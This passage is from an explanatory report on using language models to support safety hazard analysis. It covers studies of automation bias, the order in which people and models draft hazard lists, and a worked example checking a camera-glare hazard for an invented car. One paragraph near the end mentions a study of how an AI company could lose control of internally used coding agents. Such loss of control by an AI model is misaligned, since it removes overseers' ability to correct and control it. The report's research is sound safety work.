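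These figures give a rough estimate of the quantity Siddique had to assume. If developers had kept every planted fault on GPT-4's list and searched for the rest as well as unaided developers did, they would have found 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.5, or 71%. They found only 50%, so if they did keep every listed fault, they must have found about 14% of the faults missing from the list, which is 28% of the unaided rate. Siddique assumed 17%, before any cut in the schedule.

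The estimate mixes an average with a median, and some of the shortfall probably has another cause, since the faults that GPT-4 missed may have been harder for people too, as the theory of joint misses predicts. The sample was also small. Under the statistical model that Tufano and colleagues fitted, GPT-4's review could have halved or doubled a developer's odds of finding a given fault.

Even the complete list saved no time, because the developers still had to read each comment and check it against the code. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the machine's review only after the reviewer has submitted their own.

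Older psychological research helps explain why readers do not search further. In *Fault Trees*, people saw a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start, with a branch for "all other problems". When the researchers removed major branches, people should have judged "all other problems" much more likely, but they barely noticed what was missing. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake as students. Splitting one cause into two branches also made it seem more important, so a model that writes five rows about flow may make flow seem like the main danger.

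*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, but still did not adjust fully for the missing branches. A qualified HAZOP team would therefore probably do better than students but still show some bias. Both studies measured how complete readers thought a list was, and did not ask them to find the missing causes.

### Students with and without ChatGPT

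*Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (Broccia, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest negative result. Thirty-four computer engineering students in Florence inspected the requirements documents for two video games. Each document had about 40 requirements, about half of them flawed. The students looked for nine kinds of bad wording, such as vague pronouns and contradictory numbers, and judged whether each instance was harmful. Half used ChatGPT (GPT-4o or GPT-4.1) in the first session and worked alone in the second, a week later. The other half did the reverse.

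| Measure | Effect of ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Finding flaws (F1) | About 8% lower, with overlapping uncertainty ranges |
| Judging whether a flaw was harmful | None |
| Time taken | No clear difference |
| Improvement from the first session to the second | About 7% for students who started with ChatGPT, 12% for those who started without it |

The lower F1 is moderate evidence of harm, since the ranges overlap. The evidence on learning is weaker. The two groups switched in opposite directions, so the experiment also uses the difference between their improvements to measure ChatGPT's immediate effect, which is hard to separate from an effect on learning. All the students inspected the two games in the same order, so they may also have improved partly because the second document was easier.

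The task resembles hazard analysis in that the students checked requirements for nine kinds of flaw, much as analysts apply guidewords to a drawing. But the kinds of flaw were fixed in advance, the requirements were simple, and the students were beginners. Broccia and colleagues suspect that the students left part of the inspection to ChatGPT. The experiment cannot show whether an engineer with 20 years' experience would do the same.

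A larger experiment on actual hazards found the opposite. Uddin, Albert and Tamanna (2024), in *Harnessing the power of ChatGPT to promote Construction Hazard Prevention through Design*, randomly assigned 162 civil and construction engineering students to look for hazards in building designs with or without ChatGPT. Those who used it identified about 40% more hazards. An earlier experiment by Uddin and colleagues with 42 students, summarised in *How Reliable Are Large Language Models*, also found that a language model helped people recognise hazards.

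The two results are compatible. A count of hazards rises with every correct suggestion a student copies. F1 rises too, but it also falls with every false one. Students with little experience of building sites also risk little by following a model. Under Siddique's formula, someone who would find 40% of the hazards alone benefits from any model that finds more than about 37%, even with the full shadow. The formula therefore predicts that the same tool will help a student and hinder an expert. Uddin and colleagues' result fits the prediction for students, but nobody has tested the prediction for experts on hazard analysts.

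*Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) describes a planned experiment that more closely resembles reviewing a hazard list. Participants would receive ten security threats to a computer system, five realistic and five bogus, and decide which are realistic. Some participants would have a language model's help. The experiment can show how well people check a list, but not whether they look for threats missing from it.

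### Accepting wrong entries

Besides overlooking hazards missing from the list, readers can accept entries that are wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite contrary evidence. It could lead an engineer to accept an entry that wrongly describes a valve as harmless or an existing alarm as sufficient.

Most of the evidence comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and less steeply, from 82% to 46%, among very experienced ones.

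AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes nurses assessing whether cases were emergencies. Some cases were easy for the nurses but hard for the algorithm, yet when the algorithm's prediction was wrong in those cases, the nurses tended to follow it. This weakens the argument that people and models should be combined for their complementary strengths. The combination works only if people keep using their own knowledge after they see the model's answer.

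Trust can also grow with use. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced a program that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it reported at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned when the program was reliable, or become less careful. Patient mortality did not change, which offers some reassurance.

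Hazard analysts get much less feedback than radiologists. A follow-up scan can show a radiologist within weeks whether a clot was there, but a missed hazard may not cause an accident for 20 years, if it ever does. A HAZOP team that gradually stopped questioning a model would have few chances to notice.

### Who should go first

The simplest protection is for analysts to finish their own list before they see the model's. This preserves what they would have found alone, provided they have as much time as before. It also leaves a record of what the model added. But studies that directly compared the two orders do not all favour the human going first.

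Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 clinicians to different ways of diagnosing cases. In one group the AI gave its opinion first, and in another the clinician did. In both groups, the AI then wrote a synthesis that pointed out where the two agreed and disagreed. They report 85% accuracy when the AI went first, 82% when the clinician did, and 75% for clinicians who used conventional resources.

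A difference of three points is small for an experiment of this size, but it does not support the idea that machine-first work is always harmful. Siddique's formula also allows for cases where it is not. For people who are right 75% of the time alone, the threshold for the model is 73%. The synthesis may also have helped by drawing attention to disagreements, which a reader of a hazard table has to find unaided. Diagnosis is also a narrower task than hazard analysis, because one correct answer is enough, while every omission weakens a hazard analysis.

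In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026), five junior specialists diagnosed difficult hormonal disorders, read the answers of an AI called PULSE, and then diagnosed the cases again. Where they had been wrong and PULSE disagreed with them, they corrected between 35% and 47% of their diagnoses. Siddique's human-first formula assumes a similar recovery rate of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65, or 32%, for missed hazards. However, PULSE was considerably more accurate than the junior specialists, and they sometimes replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one from PULSE.

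PULSE also proposed 270 different diseases across the 82 cases, while a senior specialist proposed 209 and the junior specialists averaged 198. An analyst would want this breadth from a model that reads their list after they have finished it.

The model may lose some breadth if it sees the human list first. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that what clinicians tell a model can make its advice better or worse. Engineers can avoid this by having the model write its list without seeing theirs and comparing the two afterwards. Reverse anchoring then drops out of Siddique's formula, which raises the human-first result from 90% to 92%. In a second run, the model could read the team's list and look for gaps.

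A HAZOP team would also have to decide when to read the model's rows. If the team reads them after each node, the rows for the first pipeline may influence how it thinks about the second. Waiting until the last node is finished avoids this, but the team would need another meeting to reopen the nodes.

When engineers write their own list before seeing the model's, they give up most of the time that these tools save. In the study by Abbaspour and colleagues, the assisted group saved 80 hours because the tool proposed entries for the engineers to correct. An engineer who writes a full list first saves none of that time and also has to review the model's list. Few managers will pay for that without evidence that finding the extra hazards justifies the cost.

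Using a model only for clerical work is a compromise that takes less time. In Kenexis' *Improving HAZOP Quality and Decreasing Time Using Large Language Models*, a vendor's own case study, the team still did the analysis, but a model turned the transcript of the HAZOP meeting into documentation, and the study took less than half the time. Siddique's formula does not count the saved hours, but a team that used them to examine start-up and maintenance, which most studies neglect, could find more hazards than before. If managers cut those hours from the schedule instead, coverage does not improve.

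Engineers and models can also take turns, with the engineers correcting each answer before asking the next question. Qi and colleagues got their best STPA results this way. But ChatGPT answered first at every step, so its framing could influence engineers who have no published analysis to consult.

### When the alternative is no analysis

Siddique's comparison assumes that an experienced analyst is available, but most software teams have never employed one. Hong, Timperley and Kästner argue in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* that language models could let developers without safety training carry out a hazard analysis that would otherwise not happen. For such a team, the model's list should be compared with having no list, and even a mediocre model would improve on that.

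Hong and colleagues use the example of an app that recommends hiking trails. With GPT-4o's help, they listed 20 groups of people and organisations that the app could affect, 145 losses, and 1,159 hazards. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. They write that they would not have anticipated many of these hazards without the systematic analysis. They did not compare developers who had a model with developers who did not, so the case for wider access is an argument supported by one example.

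They also warn that untrained developers may produce a superficial analysis and rely too heavily on the model. They would like developers to do the routine work and call in safety experts selectively, so that a few experts could support many projects. But developers would have to recognise when a list needed an expert, and *Fault Trees* suggests that even people who know the subject have trouble noticing omissions.

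Condensing a long list can also group hazards that need different safeguards. Hong and colleagues supervised GPT-4o as it merged the 1,159 hazards into 50, an average of 23 entries each, and then designed safeguards for three of them. One of the 50 combines recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas, which could damage a habitat, with recommending trails in hazardous conditions, which could kill a hiker. A safety engineer would probably separate them, because a hiker needs a warning about today's conditions, while protecting a fragile habitat may require the app to stop recommending the trail altogether.

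## Checking a suggestion against models, tests, road data and accidents

Whether the model or the analysts write first, someone has to decide which of the model's suggestions are real hazards. Suppose a language model reviews the emergency brake of an automated car and suggests, "Low sun on a wet road may blind the camera." An engineer might accept this because it sounds right, or dismiss it because every driver knows about glare, but either way the engineer still doesn't know whether this car would hit anyone.

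The example below checks this suggestion in several steps. It uses the invented car from the driving scenarios, which takes half a second to react and brakes at 8 m/s² on a dry road. The camera figures are also invented.

### Writing the suggestion as a causal chain

Nobody can test the suggestion as it stands, because it does not describe what the car does or who gets hurt. The engineer therefore rewrites it along the causal chain of ISO 21448:

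1. **Condition:** the car drives at 50 km/h towards a low sun, on a road still wet from a shower.
2. **Insufficiency:** the camera cannot show very bright and very dark areas at once, so glare from the sun and the wet road hides a pedestrian.
3. **Reaction:** the car recognises the pedestrian late and brakes late.
4. **Harm:** the car hits the pedestrian.

The details of a suggestion determine what the engineers test. In one case from Wu and colleagues' benchmark of car HARAs, the experts described a car that produces unwanted drive force on a downhill road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead. In the model's version, a car accelerated on a straight road and hit the vehicle ahead. An engineer testing that version might choose a level road and a longer gap, and conclude that the driver has plenty of time to brake.

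If the engineer cannot complete the chain, the suggestion may still be true. It may be too vague, or the engineer may not know enough about cameras, so a specialist should review it before anyone deletes it.

### Linking it to the design

The next step is to look in the design documents for evidence of each link. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a record for this purpose in medical device development, called a source-linked safety item. In one example, new software changes how an infusion pump detects a blocked line. The model suggests that a late alarm could leave a patient with too little of the drug. The record connects this suggestion to the requirement for alarm timing, an earlier analysis of blocked lines, a test of the alarm's delay and a complaint about a late response.

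They also propose that experts rate the evidence as direct support, partial support, no support or contradiction. For the car, a data sheet with the camera's brightness range would be partial support. A requirement that the camera work at every sun angle would not contradict the suggestion, because the camera may not meet it.

If no document mentions glare, a suggestion that glare is a hazard lacks support, but this may be because nobody considered it. Rejecting every suggestion without a source would remove many of the hazards that the analysts had missed. Gangopadhyay and colleagues propose flagging weak support for the reviewer instead.

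The engineer also checks the chain against the system model, such as the control structure from STPA. If the brake uses only radar, glare in the camera cannot delay it, and the engineer can reject the chain for this car. The rejection may be wrong if the diagram is incomplete. For example, a simple diagram might not show that the software ignores any radar object the camera does not confirm, in which case glare can still prevent braking. Even if the engineer rejects the chain, the wet road is still a possible hazard, because it lengthens the braking distance whichever sensor the car uses.

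### Running the scenario with and without the condition

ISO 21448 calls a triggering condition "potential" until someone has established that it can start the system's reaction. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (Expósito Jiménez, Winkler and colleagues, 2023) describes how to do this with a matrix of simulations. Engineers translate the condition into limits on measurable quantities, such as visibility, light and road friction, then run the test cases with and without those limits. If the results differ, the condition is confirmed, and engineers can vary the quantities to find the threshold at which it starts to matter. The paper explains the method but reports no measured results.

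For the example, the simplest matrix has four runs at 50 km/h. On the wet road, the car brakes at 5 m/s².

| Sun | Road | Camera recognises the pedestrian at | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Dry | 40 m | 19 m | Stops |
| High | Wet | 40 m | 26 m | Stops |
| Low | Dry | 22 m | 19 m | Stops |
| Low | Wet | 20 m | 26 m | Hits the pedestrian at 28 km/h |

An engineer who tested low sun and wet roads separately would have found no problem, but the two together cause a collision, so the combination is a triggering condition for this simulated car. With a recognition distance of 20 metres, the highest speed from which the car can stop in time is just under 43 km/h.

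The engineer then repeats the last run without the reflection from the road. The camera recognises the pedestrian at 22 metres, as on the dry road, but the car still hits the pedestrian, at 23 km/h. The model's suggestion was therefore useful, but its explanation was mostly wrong. The crash happens mainly because low sun delays recognition and the wet road lengthens the braking distance. A filter that removed reflections from the camera image would not prevent it.

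Simulating conditions independently can miss effects that occur only when they are combined. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues treat heavy snow at night as two independent conditions. Both limit the amount of light, and the program applies the stricter limit. The same approach would give the example a low sun and a slippery road, but somebody would have to add the reflection, which needs both.

If the car had stopped in all four runs, the engineer could have ruled out a crash only at those values in that simulator. A faster car or a darker coat might change the result. Some of the driving simulators give the brake the pedestrian's true position, so runs in them can't test the effect of the sun. The engineer should therefore first check that lowering the sun changes what the camera detects.

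### Looking for the condition in road data

Simulated glare is only as realistic as the simulator's camera, so engineers also need recordings from real roads. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested whether a lidar detector that stays within an error limit in one condition also does so in another. The limit applied to the share of accepted detections that were wrong, such as cars that were not there.

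They chose a cut-off for uncertain detections using recordings from one condition, such as clear weather, and applied it unchanged in another, such as rain. They then calculated a 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong detections in the new condition. They called the target "applicable" there if the whole interval was within the limit, "not applicable" if the whole interval was above it, and "not determined" if the interval included the limit. In one comparison with a limit of 10%, 9% of detections were wrong in clear weather and 17% in rain.

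The answers depended heavily on how they counted the evidence. Frames from one short recording show the same cars on the same road, so they are not independent. When Patel and Jung counted every frame separately, 168 of 240 comparisons gave a definite answer. When they counted each recording once, only five did. To show that errors stay below a share α, with a probability δ of being wrong, engineers need at least

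n = ln δ / ln(1 − α)

independent recordings, and none of them may contain an error. For the example, suppose the target is that the camera misses the pedestrian in no more than 1% of drives. With δ at 2.5%, the engineers would need 368 separate drives towards a low sun on a wet road, each with a pedestrian ahead and none with a miss.

A detector can also meet a limit on wrong detections by rejecting nearly everything. At a limit of 1%, the cut-offs that met the limit in a new condition kept at most 29% of the correct detections. Patel and Jung therefore recommend a second target for missed objects, which is the target that matters for pedestrian safety.

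Searching recordings by label can miss relevant ones. Patel and Jung sorted the scenes in one public dataset by whether each description contained the word "rain". As they point out, this does not separate falling rain from a wet road, and a "clear" scene may have a road still wet from earlier rain. Low sun on a wet road is especially likely just after a shower, so an engineer who looked for it only in the rain scenes could miss most of the useful recordings.

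Records from cars already in use may contain near misses. Suppose a fleet has logged 100,000 hours without a late stop, including 500 hours of low sun on wet roads. If a pedestrian stepped in front of a car only 20 times in those 500 hours, the failure rate in such encounters could still be as high as 14%, by the same formula with δ at 5%.

Incident reports can also show whether a combination has a precedent. Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*, use a plausibility score based on reports from pilots and air traffic controllers. For two causes a and b and a given outcome, the score is

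(share of the single causes that have occurred with the outcome) + (1 if a and b have occurred together with it, otherwise 0).

If a car maker's reports included late braking in low sun and late braking on wet roads, but no case with both conditions, the example would score 1 out of 2. One precedent counts as much as a hundred, so the score does not measure how likely the event is. A low score may mean that the combination is harmless, or that nobody has reported it yet. Mascia and colleagues also warn that voluntary reports over-represent events that somebody noticed and survived. Engineers can use the score to decide which suggestions to examine first, but rejecting the low-scoring ones would remove the least familiar suggestions.

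### Deciding and recording the reason

In Gangopadhyay and colleagues' proposal, a qualified expert uses the evidence from these checks to decide whether to accept, reject, edit or split the item, or merge it with another. In this example, the existing analysis might already contain "sun dazzles camera" and "wet road lengthens braking", each with a note that the car still stops. The suggestion needs its own entry because merging it with either of these would hide that the two conditions together cause a crash.

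The record below uses most of their fields, filled in for the car.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | Low sun on a wet road can make the car brake too late for a pedestrian |
| Part of the system | Camera, pedestrian detection and emergency brake |
| Evidence | Camera data sheet; four simulation runs; one run without the reflection |
| Assumptions | Braking at 5 m/s² on a wet road; pedestrian visible from 40 m in good light |
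| Doubts | No test with a real camera; too few recorded drives |
| Decision | Accepted after editing |
| Reason | The car stops in each condition alone but not in both together |
| Later changes | Repeat the runs if the camera, its software or the tyres change |

The expert might then limit the car to 40 km/h when the sun is low and the road is wet. At that speed, the car needs 18 metres to stop and recognises the pedestrian at 20 metres. The limit works only if the car can detect both conditions, so detecting them becomes a new requirement that also needs testing.

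It is just as important to record why a suggestion was rejected. If an engineer rejected one because the car's automatic brake used only radar, and the next model adds a camera, the team can see from the record that the reason no longer applies. The record also keeps later researchers from counting the hazard as one the team missed.

Records can contain errors. When Tetteh and colleagues applied their STPA tool to itself, the hazards it listed included items being linked to the wrong source and a failed analysis appearing in the exported report as if it had passed its checks. Gangopadhyay and colleagues have not yet tested whether their records help experts. They plan to test this on unpublished or newly built cases, and would not count finding more hazards as success unless the quality of the review also improved.

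### Finding conditions that nobody suggested

Each check described so far starts with a suggestion, so none can reveal a hazard that both the analysts and the language model missed. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2021) starts instead with recorded failures that the known triggering conditions do not explain.

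Their system was a set of lidars on a car, driven mostly on European motorways. Two experts drew a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which conditions affect which others. In their network, weather affects the road surface and the light, and these affect reflections. Whether the lidar misses a vehicle depends on reflections, objects blocking the view and objects partly outside it. A program estimated the probabilities from 80% of the data by dividing the number of missed vehicles by the total number of vehicles for each combination of conditions.

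The program then looked for surprises in the remaining 20%. Suppose the network gives a 1% chance of missing a vehicle in full view, and the lidar misses one. In simplified form, the program calculates

p = (k + 1) / (M + 1),

where M is the number of training observations and k is the number that were at least as improbable under the network. It treats the miss as surprising if p is at most 5%, and flags a scene if more than 5% of the vehicles in it are surprising. In a scene with 20 vehicles, two surprises are enough.

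On average, the program flagged 3.7% of the test scenes, few enough for people to examine. Across three tests, covering missed vehicles, blocked views and reflections, the experts studied 206 flagged scenes and found a possible new condition in 111. They could not explain the other 95, which might be chance events or might share a condition that neither expert recognised.

To test a proposed condition, Adee and colleagues added it to the network, relearned the probabilities and counted the scenes flagged as surprising. A good explanation should lower that number.

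| Proposed change to the network | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density affects missed vehicles | −25% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects blocked views | −50% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects reflections | +8% | Rejected |
| Being on a motorway or in a city affects missed vehicles | −4% | Inconclusive, too little city data |
| Being parked, stopped or moving affects missed vehicles | +29% | Rejected |
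| Remove "partly outside the view" as a cause of missed vehicles | +0.5% | Inconclusive |

The rejections make the acceptances more convincing because they show that adding a condition does not automatically improve the score. However, the experts found their explanations in the same set of recordings they later used to test them, so the improvements may be smaller in new data.

Traffic density was also new only in that the network lacked it. Adee and colleagues already name it in their introduction as something that can affect a lidar. More unusual candidates included cars loaded on a trailer, which appeared in five scenes, and a neighbouring lane at a different height, which appeared in three. The researchers could not test either candidate because nobody had labelled the recordings for it. The least familiar conditions will often lack the labels needed to test them, since people label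 data for what they already consider important.

Adee and colleagues used only human experts, but a language model could suggest explanations for the 95 unexplained scenes. This would be a narrower task than listing every hazard of a lidar. The method depends on what the car has recorded. If the car never drove towards a low sun on a wet road, no scene would reveal that condition. Adee and colleagues acknowledge that the network may remain incomplete even after several rounds.

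### The accident test

Researchers could use an accident to test a model's whole list of hazards. They would give the model only documents written before the accident, have it list the hazards, and check whether the list includes the cause. The accident would have to be later than the model's training data, so that the model could not have learned the cause in training. There is no known published result from such a test of a language model, but researchers have come close in two ways.

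In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) took 103 American investigation reports on transport and chemical accidents, all released in 2025 or later, removed the investigators' conclusions and gave the remaining facts to 15 models. Each model proposed explanations, and another language model compared the proposals in pairs. The explanations drawn from the original reports ranked second, behind Claude Sonnet 4.6's and ahead of the other 14 models'.

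This is a test of diagnosis. A model told that a tank overflowed while its alarm stayed silent can work backwards to the level sensor. Before the accident, it would have had to pick out that sensor from hundreds of parts. The judge also rated the quality of the explanations without checking whether they included the true cause. Some of the accidents may have happened years before the reports appeared, so news coverage of them could have been in the models' training data.

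Mascia and colleagues gave their models one of ten outcomes, such as a crew diverting to another airport, without the facts of a particular incident, and had them write a scenario that could lead to it. They compared each scenario with 1,993 real reports that they had held back. With the best setup, the contributing factors were about as close to the nearest real report as those produced by older search programs, and closer than random combinations.

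However, they split the reports at random instead of by date, so the test does not show that a model can anticipate later incidents. They acknowledge that the test also rewards scenarios that resemble past ones. The three models were small, with about 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the result is weak evidence of what a leading model could do.

Human analysts have found real flaws this way. Staff at the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, learned STPA and used it to find control-system flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked.

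A robotaxi accident shows how a full test could work. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres.

1. Collect descriptions of the car, its ODD and its behaviour after a collision, all dated before 2 October 2023.
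2. Choose a model whose training data ends before that date, and turn off its access to the internet.
3. Fix the prompt and the maximum length of the list in advance.
4. Have someone who has not seen the list write down what would count as a match.
5. Have graders who do not know which hazard caused the accident compare the list with the real cause and several invented ones.
6. Make the same comparison with the company's own hazard analysis from before the accident.

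The fourth step needs the most thought. "The car hits a pedestrian" is too broad, because every list would include it. "The car moves off after a collision with someone underneath" should count, even if the model did not predict why the software would make that decision. A tool that creates a slot for every control action would have prompted analysts to consider this under "pull over, provided when unsafe", but only if somebody had listed pulling over as one of the car's actions.

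A current model would be unsuitable for a test on this accident because its training data probably includes accounts of it. Meta's Llama 2 was released in July 2023, before the accident, but testing it would show only what an old model can do. To test a 2026 model, researchers would need accidents that happened after its training data ends, and they would have to wait for those accidents to be investigated.

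They would also need many accidents. If a model listed the cause of 14 out of 20 accidents, its true success rate could be between about 46% and 88%.

Engineers usually add safeguards against the hazards they recognise, so the hazards that still cause accidents are more likely to be ones they missed or underestimated. This makes accidents a demanding test of whether a model can find hazards that analysts missed. The most important result would be the number of accident causes that appear on the model's list but not in the company's own analysis. Such a match would not show that the model could have prevented the accident, because the engineers might have rejected the suggestion.

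### What a safety case can claim

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The low-sun evidence could support a claim about this car, because the simulations do not depend on who suggested the condition. However, a claim about how complete the hazard list is depends on how well people and models searched.

Research teams that use language models for this work make modest claims. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied how an AI company could lose control of coding agents it uses internally. One language model wrote possible loss scenarios for each unsafe control action, and another grouped them into types. The researchers describe the result as "a set of candidates rather than a complete list", because a model's help can skew which scenarios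 people consider. They also report discarding two patterns from another part of the analysis, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed, and the other because it was ordinary software quality management.

Mascia and colleagues likewise write that their scenarios do not count towards certifying an aircraft. Qualified analysts have to review them and decide which to enter in the hazard log. They add that formal acceptance of the tool would require trials on real certification projects and a stated operational design domain for the language model itself.

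The two car standards mainly affect how engineers test the suggestion. According to Patel and Jung, ISO 21448 requires engineers to evaluate how the system responds to triggering conditions, but its example of a statistical argument assumes a single environment. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, requires developers to identify and report cases where an AI system meets its safety requirements for only some inputs. It also warns against using nearly identical frames in both the training and test data. These rules would apply to the camera's pedestrian detector whether a person or a language model suggested low sun.

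Other documents deal with AI as a tool for engineers. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), technical report TR 5469, includes the use of AI to design and develop safety-related functions. This arguably covers writing a hazard analysis, because the safety requirements follow from it. Part 1 of a draft specification, TS 22440, will set requirements and also cover the use of AI to verify such functions, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. Part 3, which ISO/IEC lists under the same title as the technical report, will contain examples. It was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

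For the invented car, the evidence needed depends on the claim.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Low sun on a wet road can make this car brake too late | The simulation matrix, repeated with a real camera on a test track |
| A limit of 40 km/h prevents the crash | Further tests, including whether the car detects low sun and wet roads |
| Engineers reviewed every suggestion from the model | The full records, including rejected items and the reasons |
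| The model adds hazards that the company's analysts miss | A blind comparison with lists that the analysts finished first |
| The hazard list is complete | No known test can show this |

Running the model until it suggests nothing new, or estimating the number of remaining hazards by capture-recapture, can wrongly suggest that few remain if the analysts and the model miss the same ones. The team's claim would be easier to defend if the team listed the methods it used, the conditions it tested and the events, such as a near miss or a new camera, that would make it reopen the analysis.
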